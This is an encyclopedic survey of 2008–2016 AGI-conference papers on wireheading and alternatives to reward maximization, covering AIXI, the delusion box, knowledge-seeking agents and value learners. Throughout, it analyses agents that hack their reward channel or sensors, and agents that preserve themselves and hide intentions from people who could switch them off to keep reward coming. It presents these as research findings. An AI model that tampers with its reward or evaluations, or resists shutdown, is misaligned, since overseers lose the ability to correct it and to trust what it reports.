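# Value-learning and model-based utility proposals at the early AGI conferences

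## Reward-maximizing agents and the AGI conferences

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. A conference series on AGI began in 2008, and between 2011 and 2016 some of its contributors studied a problem with how learning machines are given goals. The usual method is to send the machine a number, called the reward, that goes up when the machine does well. For a capable enough machine, the easiest way to get a high reward may be to take over whatever produces it. Some contributors tried to show exactly when that would happen. Others designed agents with a different kind of goal, such as a function that scores the agent's whole record of experience, a function that scores the state of the world as the agent has come to understand it, or a function that the agent must itself work out from evidence.

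Nearly all of this work shares one mathematical setting, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 onwards.

### Agents, histories and predictions

In each cycle, an agent outputs an action and its environment returns an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, is the interaction history, written h. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts almost no restriction on the agent or the environment, so an action or observation may depend on anything that came earlier. The model idealizes the two as separate machines with private memories that exchange only actions and observations, so nothing in the environment can read or damage the agent's program.

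To choose well, the agent needs to measure how good each outcome is and how likely it is. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. *Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005) illustrates this with a robot that finds pets. A turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One action brings a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 6 − 4 = 2. Another brings a cat with probability 0.8 and a spider with probability 0.05, so its expected utility is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The robot should take the second action, even though only the first can produce the best outcome.

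Over many cycles, the same calculation becomes a tree whose leaves are complete histories. The agent takes the maximum over actions at each branching where it acts, and the average over observations where the environment produces one. In effect, the agent plans its whole life before its first move, including a response to every possible sequence of observations.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and an agent in an unknown world cannot look them up. Hutter's solution extends a theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff. Treat every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment: a program takes actions as input and prints observations. Give a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so that each extra bit halves it. Discard every program that would have printed something other than what the agent has actually seen. The probability of the next observation o, after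 history h and action a, is then the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs predicting o:

$$P(o \mid ha) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } hao} 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Suppose that only three programs survive, one of 10 bits and two of 12. The short program predicts that a lamp will light, and the two longer ones predict that it will stay dark. The short program has four times the weight of each longer one, so the agent gives the lamp a 4/6 probability of lighting. If the lamp stays dark, the agent eliminates the short program and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. The agent learns only by eliminating programs in this way. It needs no prior knowledge of lamps, but it must assume that some program describes the environment and that shorter programs deserve more trust.

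### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that results when the planning tree uses these predictions and the quantity to maximize is reward. Each observation now has two parts, an ordinary observation o (a camera image, say) and a real number r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line, for an agent in cycle k with a lifetime of m cycles:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

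The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer that runs program q on the agent's actions, and the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given stream of observations and rewards. The square brackets contain the total reward remaining in that stream. The alternating sums and maxima form the tree. The agent takes the action with the greatest expected total future reward, averaged over every program that fits the past, with simpler programs given more weight.

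No computer can carry out this rule. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing their next output, and no general procedure can tell which ones. A computer can, however, run more programs for longer and keep revising its choice. Hutter's first report on the model, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), holds that such a procedure eventually arrives at the right action, although nobody could ever be sure that it had. Logicians call such a quantity limit computable. Anything beyond that level, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains, requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell which programs stop. Hutter's claim was slightly too strong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that AIXI is by default not even limit computable, but that an agent that only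 has to come within a small margin of the best value is. Without that margin, if two actions are worth exactly the same, ever better estimates can keep swapping their order forever.

Scaled-down versions of the ideal agent do run. Hutter reports that one approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But the papers on wireheading mostly analyze the ideal agent, and for good reason. Ring and Orseau remark in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. If such an agent goes wrong, the fault must lie in its goal rather than in weak planning or too little data.

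### Reward and utility

AIXI's rule contains no reference to chess, poker or people, so its designers can tell the agent what they want only through the rewards r. Hutter intended this, and explains in the 2003 article that humans will be part of the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

A utility function in the wider sense needs no such messages, because the agent evaluates it for itself. Ring and Orseau give a general form in which AIXI is one case among many. An agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history, a prior ρ over environments, and a horizon function w, which says how much each future moment counts. At time t the value of a history is

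$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

where |h| is the length of the history. Set u(h) equal to the latest reward, use the program weights for ρ, and the result is a reinforcement learner of AIXI's type. Set u(h) to something else and the same planner pursues a different end.

Reward is therefore formally one choice of utility function, and the dispute is about whether it is a good one. With reward, something external evaluates the agent and sends it the result through a channel. That channel is part of the world, so the agent's actions can affect it. With other kinds of utility function, the standard of evaluation is part of the agent's own definition, though the agent must still apply it using only the history.

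Hay's 2005 talk had already drawn the distinction, and two of its examples show why it matters what the utility function scores. The first is a thermostat that loses utility with the square of the difference between the room's temperature and a set point. Hay assumes perfect readings, so the reading and the room's temperature are interchangeable. Without that assumption the two can differ, and an agent that scores the reading can gain utility by warming the sensor while the room stays cold. To score the room's temperature instead, the agent also needs the probability of each possible temperature given everything it has seen and done. If it knows that it has warmed the sensor, it will then discount the reading. In the second example the environment is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules. The agent sees and controls only parts of the board, but its utility is the number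 of gliders, which are small moving patterns, on the whole board.

The further ingredient has a drawback, which Hay also points out. An agent can check its predictions about observations against each new observation and learn from its errors. In general, it can't check its beliefs about the hidden state of the room or the board this way, because it never sees that state directly. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward is part of the agent's input. This advantage partly explains why reward is the default.

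Hay rejected reward maximization because even a reward maximizer with perfect knowledge of its environment would not be optimal by human standards. People don't judge a machine's success by how much reward it receives. Maximizing reward serves human ends only if the environment reliably ties reward to things people care about, and if that tie is imperfect, the agent will generally fail to deliver them. Programming in the human utility function would not work either, because nobody knows it well enough. Hay therefore suggested agents that learn it, perhaps formalized as a problem in which the machine must discover and carry out the utility function of another agent in its environment. The talk left this formalization to future work.

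### Wireheading

A reward-maximizing agent might wirehead, which means obtaining high reward by controlling the reward signal or its source instead of doing the intended task. The term comes from neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a small electric current through electrodes in certain regions of the brain. Food and sex normally matter to a rat partly because they are pleasant, and the current provided that pleasure, or something like it, without either.

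In the 2003 article, Hutter notes that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback", but he considers the problem minor. He expects AIXI to resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because the hack is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. The 2012 survey repeats this view. The argument depends on the agent's circumstances, because AIXI's formula contains no term for survival, which matters to the agent only as a means to later reward. If an agent could seize the signal and keep itself running, Hutter's reason for restraint would no longer apply.

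Both texts also partly concede the point elsewhere. Hutter writes that an intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward, and the 2003 article treats this as a problem that any successful AI will cause, not just AIXI. But a teacher who hands out reward is a source of the signal, just as a wire is, and it is hard to see why an agent that would threaten the teacher would leave the wire alone.

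Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion formally in 2011 with the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

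Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, brought the word to the first AGI conference. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function amounts to maximizing that count, a subprogram can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro's one-sentence remedy is to define the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world, which he says removes the problem. The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy leaves nearly all of the design open, because a robot can learn what happens in the world only through its sensors and the conclusions it draws from them.

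### The conferences and their prizes

That first conference met at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, avoid being switched off, and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. The abstract also predicts two drives that work against wireheading. Almost all systems, it says, will protect their utility functions from modification and "their utility measurement systems from corruption". The reasoning is that an agent judges any change to its goals by its current goals, which a future self with different goals would serve badly. On these arguments, a reward maximizer that corrupts its own signal and a utility maximizer that protects its utility function are both acting rationally, and which one a designer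 gets depends on how the goal is built into the system.

These remarks became a topic of research at AGI-11, held in Mountain View, California, on 3–6 August 2011. The conference received more than 100 submissions and accepted 27% of them as full papers, according to its *Accepted Papers* (2011) page. Daniel Dewey presented a proposal for agents that learn what to value. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring presented the delusion box paper and a companion paper on agents that can modify their own code. They won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for the two papers, which AGI-11 praised on its *Prizes* page as steps from the abstract mathematics of AGI towards systems embedded in the real world.

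The next year's conference, AGI-12, was held at the University of Oxford on 8–11 December 2012. Its last two days also served as a separate meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI, called AGI-Impacts. According to Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), AGI-Impacts accepted 11 of 39 submissions, and most of the roughly 150 people at the main conference also attended it. Some of the AGI-Impacts papers appeared in a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, including one by Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov on AIXI-like agents that learn values from others.

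For that double event, the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a $1,000 prize for work on safe architectures or goals for AGI, according to the call for papers on the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) page. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announces that Bill Hibbard won this Turing Prize for *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. The paper describes an agent that first learns a model of the world and then acts on human values. The same newsletter lists Hibbard among the institute's new research associates, so the award was not entirely independent.

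Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had worked on the question for more than a decade. "I'm not trying to create AI," Hibbard said in the university's *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012), comparing the work to the study of climate change, another unintended consequence. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building what they learned into more powerful machines as the source of their reinforcement. A 2008 article returned to the idea. The proposal replaces the teacher's button with a learned judgement about people, which is a step towards Hay's learned utility function. But the judgement still depends on input from the machine's sensors, so a machine that controls what its cameras see can show itself smiling faces.

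AGI-16, the last conference in the period relevant here, took place in New York in July 2016. Tom Everitt, who had received an AGI-11 student travel prize while at Stockholm University, returned with two papers written with Hutter and others. One was about agents that modify their own utility functions, and the other was about a way to learn values from a reward signal without wireheading.

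## The delusion box: Ring and Orseau, 2011

Omohundro's chess robot could cheat because its own subprograms could change the register that held its win count. Ring and Orseau start from the more general point that any agent in the real world will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever reaches its sensors. A robot that can't touch its reward register might still hold a photograph in front of its camera. The delusion box adds this possibility to Hutter's setting, and Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use it.

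Ring and Orseau present their answers as seven "statements" supported by "arguments", words they chose because most of the results fall short of theorems with proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011; published in the AGI journal in 2012) likewise describes the arguments about the box as formally written but incomplete as proofs.

### The device

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. An inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the delusion box turns it into the observation o that the agent receives. The box does this with a function d, which takes an observation and returns an observation:

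$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$$

The second equation shows that the agent controls the box. Every action a has two components. The first, aᵉ, acts on the inner environment in the ordinary way. The second, d, is a program that the box runs on the agent's observations. At the start, the box runs the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. A program that always prints the same picture would cut the agent off from the world. A subtler program could leave the camera image alone and replace only the reward.

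The agent has to learn that its actions have these two components, and P(DB) is the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their arguments require. This is a large assumption for AIXI. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI in general explores too little to be sure of eventually matching the best policy, so it could settle into earning reward without the box and never find it.

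However, a capable agent may not need to find it by trial and error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system with a deep understanding of computers could infer that all its past rewards came from a number in a memory location. It could then predict the effect of overwriting that number without having tried it.

### Four agents

The paper's four agents all plan with the same value formula, which has a utility function u, a prior ρ and a horizon function w. They differ only in u and w. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all environments consistent with the history h.

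| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Counts each step equally, up to m steps ahead |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest observation correctly; otherwise 0 | Counts each step equally, up to m steps ahead |
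| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Counts only the moment m steps ahead |

Nothing in the set-up depends on AIXI's particular way of assigning probabilities. As Hibbard notes, ρ can be any probability distribution over histories.

### The reinforcement learner

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. The agent can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Only doubt about whether the box exists could stop the agent from using it, and Ring and Orseau calculate how much doubt is enough.

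Let r̄ be the average reward that the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Suppose that it tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent gets 1 per step, and if not, it gets at least 0, so trying is worth at least P(DB). Now suppose that it doesn't try. If the box exists, the agent gets r̄, and if not, it gets at most 1, so abstaining is worth at most P(DB)·r̄ + 1 − P(DB). Trying is certainly better once the lowest value of trying exceeds the highest value of abstaining:

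$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3, so an agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. With r̄ = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. Only an agent that expects the maximum reward from honest work would never use the box.

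These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes the worst outcome for a failed attempt and the best outcome for honest work in a world without a box. If honest work earns 0.5 whether or not there is a box, the agent will try the box once P(DB) exceeds 1/2.

### Agents without a reward signal

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will also use the box, even though it receives no reward. Its utility function is u(h) = g(o₁, …, o_|h|), where g checks whether the observations so far satisfy the goal, and the box can produce whatever observations g requires.

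This agent benefits from the box because it can satisfy the goal sooner. Let n be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, l the number of actions needed to reach the goal in the inner environment, and P(DB) the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Each step of delay halves the utility, so using the box is worth at least P(DB)·2⁻ⁿ, and reaching the goal in the inner environment is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent will therefore use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ, if not sooner. This threshold falls as l grows, so the agent needs less evidence for the box when the real task takes longer. For example, if the goal is to see a finished bridge, a single image would satisfy it, and building the bridge takes 11 steps, then the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will choose the box even if it gives the box only a one in 500 chance of existing.

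Replacing reward with a utility function is therefore not enough to prevent wireheading. Because g takes only observations as input, it gives the same score to a history in which the agent built the bridge and one in which it printed a picture of a bridge. The agent's utility depends on what it sees, whereas Omohundro advised defining utility by what should happen in the world.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards the box as the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading beyond reinforcement learners, though he agrees that it matches the rat experiments precisely only for them. An agent without a reward arguably cannot wirehead in the original sense, but if it uses the box to delude itself, it still fails at its task, such as building a bridge.

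Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly as often as possible. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of environments, so the agent makes at most about −log₂ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true environment q. If q has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is about 100 errors. But the set of all environments that contain a delusion box has a much larger total weight, say 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent needs only about 10 errors to conclude that it has a box, long before it understands the rest of the world. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to print something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts it perfectly from then on.

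Ring and Orseau compare the agents' use of the delusion box to human drug use. The reinforcement learner fares better than an addict in one respect, because it keeps its ability to reason and can fake its reward without altering its other observations of the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

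The knowledge-seeking agent maximizes −ρ(h), so it tries to bring about a history to which its prior assigned the lowest possible probability. In a deterministic world, an improbable history rules out many possible environments, so the agent learns a lot from it. The horizon function counts only one future moment, so only how much the agent knows by then matters.

The box is of little use to the agent, as a small example shows. Suppose four environments are still possible, each with a prior weight of 0.01, so the agent's utility is −0.04. All four contain a delusion box but differ in what lies behind it. If the agent sets the box to print 0101, all four environments predict that output, so the agent eliminates none of them and its utility stays at −0.04. If it leaves the box alone and sees something that only one of the four predicts, it eliminates the other three and its utility rises to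 −0.01.

The general argument for Statement 4 has the same form. No program the agent sends to the box can bring ρ(h) below the total weight of all environments that contain a box, whereas unaltered observations can bring it down towards the weight of the single true environment. The agent will therefore "not consistently" use the box, although it might use it occasionally, for instance to learn how it works.

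Statement 4 covers only an idealized agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment but scores histories by the ignorant prior ρ. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly and assume this in their conclusions, but they give no separate argument for it.

### Survival

Up to this point the agents are immortal and lose nothing by deluding themselves. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is there. The agent also chooses its own next code, an idea introduced in their companion paper on self-modification. The agent is now mortal in the sense that different code that does not pursue its utility function may replace it.

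For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. According to Statement 5, such an agent will stop exploring in some environments. For example, one action might delete the agent's code for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this deletion likely enough, it will never take that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

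According to Statement 6, the optimal reinforcement learner and the optimal survival agent behave identically when given the delusion box under two conditions. First, the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box print 0. Second, the agent can fake its reward while still receiving everything that the inner environment sends. An intact agent will then set its reward to 1 at every step, and a replaced agent will receive 0. The reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact, and the two agents also have the same horizon function.

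The equivalence depends heavily on the simpleton, because Ring and Orseau stipulate that replacing the code always destroys the reward. If the box kept printing 1 after the replacement, the reinforcement learner would have no reason to resist it. The equivalence also applies only to optimal agents that already know their environment, though Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect learning agents to converge on the same behaviour.

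The underlying mechanism doesn't depend on the special case. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe an agent that can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance at each step that the interaction ends. If the reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The agent gives up the double reward to keep the interaction going, although its goal doesn't mention survival. An agent that expects maximum reward forever from a delusion box would lose even more if the interaction ended.

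In Statement 6, the agent hacks its reward channel and then protects itself to keep the reward coming. Hutter's argument that the need to survive would restrain AIXI therefore fails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reaches the same conclusion about future AI systems, arguing that the prospect of tampering with its reward later gives an agent a strong reason to preserve itself now and to hide its intentions from people who could switch it off.

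Ring and Orseau are less definite about the other agents. The goal-seeker may hide, remove threats or negotiate to reach a safe state in which to use the box, or it may pursue its goal honestly if that is less dangerous. The predictor needs information about the world to stay alive but makes prediction errors whenever it looks.

According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. The argument uses a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. This agent must stay intact to be surprised, but survival alone does not guarantee surprises, so it must also keep investigating the world, if somewhat more timidly than an immortal agent would.

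### Knowledge-seeking as an answer to wireheading

Because only the knowledge-seeker behaves as designed, Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best kind of agent on which to base an AGI. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent already knows whatever it puts into its own input, so it learns nothing from it. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but was not certain. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau developed the agent further as one that needs no teacher, and proved that for some horizon functions it eventually explores its world optimally.

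Orseau also admitted in the interview that the 2011 agent has a serious flaw because it works only in deterministic environments. If the agent watches a series of fair coin flips, each flip halves the probability of the history, so the utility −ρ(h) keeps improving for as long as the agent watches. In a deterministic environment, by contrast, ρ(h) never falls below the weight of the true environment, so the agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches that level. The agent may therefore watch the static on a detuned television forever, and Orseau accepted that one could call this self-delusion.

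The flaw affects Statement 4 directly. According to Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), whether the knowledge-seeker avoids the box depends on the box being unable to generate random observations. If the box could generate them, it would attract the agent just as a detuned television would.

*AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis behind the survey by Aslanides and colleagues, reports a test of this weakness in a small simulated maze. A tile next to the agent's starting point emitted random observations. The agent with the 2011 utility function stopped exploring and watched the tile.

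Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had by then repaired the design. Their agent values the reduction in its own uncertainty about which environment is the true one:

$$u = \text{uncertainty before the observation} - \text{uncertainty after it}$$

Here uncertainty means the entropy of the agent's beliefs, a standard measure of how widely the agent spreads probability over the possible environments. A coin flip may be surprising, but it doesn't change which environments the agent considers likely, so it has no value to the agent. In the maze test, the repaired agent ignored the noisy tile and explored normally. By the same reasoning, a delusion box that prints random observations should not attract it.

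The repair doesn't answer Hibbard's main objection. Hibbard accepts that knowledge-seekers mostly avoid the box, but points out that their utility and horizon functions are very specialized, whereas people want to build agents for many different purposes. Neither −ρ(h) nor the repaired formula has a place to specify that the agent should build a bridge or cure a disease, so a knowledge-seeker would do these things only if they were informative.

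Curiosity alone does not make an agent safe. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that knowledge-seekers are still prone to using harmful means to their ends, such as taking resources from people or resisting shutdown. This concern applies to Orseau's agents, since an agent cannot learn once it is switched off. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that a drive to reduce uncertainty leads an agent to seek power directly, because it favours situations in which the agent has many options. Their analysis concerns a learning version of AIXI that also maximizes reward, so it applies to Orseau's agents only by analogy.

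If Orseau's guess about uniqueness were right, any agent with a goal chosen by people would be open to self-delusion. Hibbard tries to show that the guess is wrong by proposing a utility function computed from a learned model of the world.

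## Observation-utility maximizers and value learners: Dewey, 2011

Before Hibbard, Daniel Dewey had also looked for a goal that people could choose and an agent could not fake. At AGI-11, he proposed two kinds of agent that have no reward signal. An observation-utility maximizer has a fixed utility function that scores its whole interaction history. A value learner does not know which utility function is right and treats its interaction history as evidence.

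*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which machines more intelligent than people repeatedly improve themselves. The fate of human values would then depend on those machines' goals. Dewey therefore asks which ways of giving an agent its goal would still work if the agent were far more intelligent than its designers.

### Agent functions and machines

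An agent function is a rule that gives an action for every possible interaction history. An implementation is a physical machine that computes the function as long as nothing interferes with it. Dewey separates the two because only the machine is part of the world, where accidents, people and its own actions can change it. If a chess robot drops a weight on its own processor, the agent function still gives a move for every position, but the robot no longer plays those moves.

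Hutter's model leaves out this difference because it places the agent outside its environment. His formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. Dewey's decision rules instead sum over complete histories, using a probability function that predicts the agent's later actions along with its observations. This function can therefore include futures in which damage or reprogramming has changed what the machine does. However, Dewey does not specify the function, so the rules do not explain how an agent would make these predictions.

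### Why intelligence makes a reward maximizer harder to use

Let h be the history so far, a a possible next action in cycle k, and H a complete history that begins with h and a and runs to the agent's last cycle, m. A reinforcement learner chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{H} P(H \mid ha)\,[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$$

Under this rule, the agent's only goal is reward, so designers who want different behaviour can only arrange the agent's surroundings so that the behaviour they want earns the most reward.

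That works while the agent knows of no easier way to get the reward. As the agent becomes more intelligent, it finds easier ways, and the designers have to anticipate and block each one, so the agent becomes harder to use. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a chess program, which will try to win if moderately intelligent but will tamper with its sensors if intelligent enough.

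### A fixed utility function over histories

The observation-utility maximizer replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed function U of the complete history:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{H} P(H \mid ha)\,U(H)$$

This seemingly small change alters what the agent has reason to control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of their own environment, explains this with a reward button that designers build into the agent as a black box. Even if the box is intelligent enough to work out what people would want to reward, and punishes any attempt to modify it, an agent that wants a high output from the box still has a reason to take control of it. Suppose instead that the agent predicts the outcome of each plan, uses the current box to score that outcome, and picks the plan with the highest score. The box then gives a low score to plans for hacking it. *Embedded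 Agency* notes that a capable reinforcement learner would work against one safeguard after another, but that the problem "vanishes" with this change.

Dewey considers three ways in which such an agent might still cheat. One is to rewrite its own utility function, for instance so that every history scores 1. But the agent judges this change by its present U. If U values bridges and the change would lead to a future without them, the change scores badly. Omohundro had given the same reason for expecting agents to protect their goals.

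The agent also has no reason to falsify its memories, because U scores the actions and observations that actually occur, and the agent uses its stored record only to keep track of them. If it falsely remembered finishing a bridge, the actual history would still not include building one, and the agent would stop work too early.

Finally, the agent might tamper with its sensors, as the delusion box allows. Dewey answers that tampering leaves evidence in the history. If the agent covers its camera with a picture of a bridge, the history includes that action, and U can give the history a low score. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent lacks this protection because its utility function ignores the actions.

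### The knowledge that U must contain

The argument about sensors shows only that a suitable U could penalize tampering. An action in the history is just a command, such as "move the left arm forward", which may lay a brick or cover the camera depending on where the robot is standing. To score the history correctly, U must determine from everything before the command which of these happened and whether the later images are still reliable.

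In *The Wirehead Problem*, an online talk on machine intelligence, Tyler gives a larger version of Hay's thermostat problem. A superintelligent machine meant to cool the planet by minimizing the readings of some thermometers may put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

Suppose instead that U scores a history by the probability, given that history, that the planet has cooled. Say this probability starts at 10% and rises to 90% if the readings fall while the thermometers stay in place. If the readings fall because the agent has put the thermometers in nitrogen, they are no evidence about the planet, so the probability should stay at 10% and the agent gains nothing. But U can score both histories correctly only if it includes the fact that nitrogen chills a thermometer without chilling the planet. Without that fact, U would give both histories 90%, and the agent would use the nitrogen.

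The agent's own learning can't repair such a U either. The agent may come to understand thermometers perfectly, but that understanding goes into P, which predicts what will happen. U is fixed from the start, and the agent acts on U's scores even if P implies that they rest on a wrong interpretation of the evidence.

An early draft of the paper gave this step a term of its own. Tyler (2011) brought the draft to a Usenet discussion group in April of that year, in a thread that was also titled *Learning What to Value*. In the draft, utility belongs to an "outcome", the overall effect of the agent's dealings with its environment. If w is an outcome, then a history is worth

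$$U(H) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid H)\,u(w)$$

Curt Welch, another participant, objected that outcomes add nothing, because the whole sum is just a fixed function of the history. This is mathematically correct, but the longer form is more informative because it includes P(w | H), which has to contain the judgement about sensors.

The draft also states that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. The maximizer imitates a given agent if U is 1 for every history in which the actions are those the agent would take, and 0 for every other history. Observation-utility maximizers therefore include both the reward maximizer that Dewey wanted to replace and the goal-seeker that deludes itself. Everitt and Hutter likewise point out that some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion. Safety thus depends on the particular U, which the decision rule does not help to find. *Universal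 agents and utility functions*, a forum post that cites Dewey, calls the task of describing the patterns we value in the world "strictly harder" than specifying rewards.

### Early replies

Welch's objection is more basic. An observation-utility maximizer needs hardware to calculate U, and Welch regards it as two machines, one that calculates a value and one that picks actions to maximize the first machine's output. The first machine is a physical object that the agent can modify, so wireheading returns. In effect, Welch applies Dewey's distinction between a function and its implementation to the utility function itself.

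Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the machine uses the hardware. If it predicts what the hardware will output after each plan and maximizes that output, it is a reward maximizer with an internal source of reward. If it instead uses the current hardware to score each predicted history, a plan to tamper with the hardware gets a low score. Dewey's formula describes the second design but doesn't guarantee that engineers will succeed in building it, and the two designs might behave identically until an opportunity to tamper arises.

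Tyler took a position between the two. He saw some advantage in putting the evaluation inside the agent, because designers can then specify the goal directly, whereas a reinforcement learner has to reconstruct it from a signal. But he thought such systems would probably still wirehead unless their designers took special care. In *The Wirehead Problem*, he requires that the agent judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and that those goals accurately represent the state the agent is supposed to produce. He expects the second requirement to cause most of the trouble, which fits the thermometer example. He also notes that nobody has rigorously proved that real systems will keep stable goals once they can modify themselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly concluded in a 2013 survey that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving optimizers remained unsolved,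 although many people believed that such machines would choose not to do it.

Tyler also claimed to have had the idea of the fixed-utility agent first. He said that Dewey was doing exactly what Tyler had done in earlier work, but that value learners went further. If he meant that nobody came before him, the claim is doubtful. His own talk credits Yudkowsky with pioneering the idea of agents that do not want to change their goals, and Hay, whom Dewey cites, had already described agents that maximize the expected utility of complete histories.

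### Value learners

If nobody can write down the right U, an agent might learn it. Dewey's value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how strongly any history supports each of them. Its decision rule is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{H} P_1(H \mid ha) \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid H)\,U(H)$$

P₁ predicts histories, as before. P₂(U | H) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in H. The agent scores each possible future by averaging the utility functions in the pool, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one given what the agent would have learned by then. According to the paper's abstract, designers can make such an agent learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, as long as they give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function.

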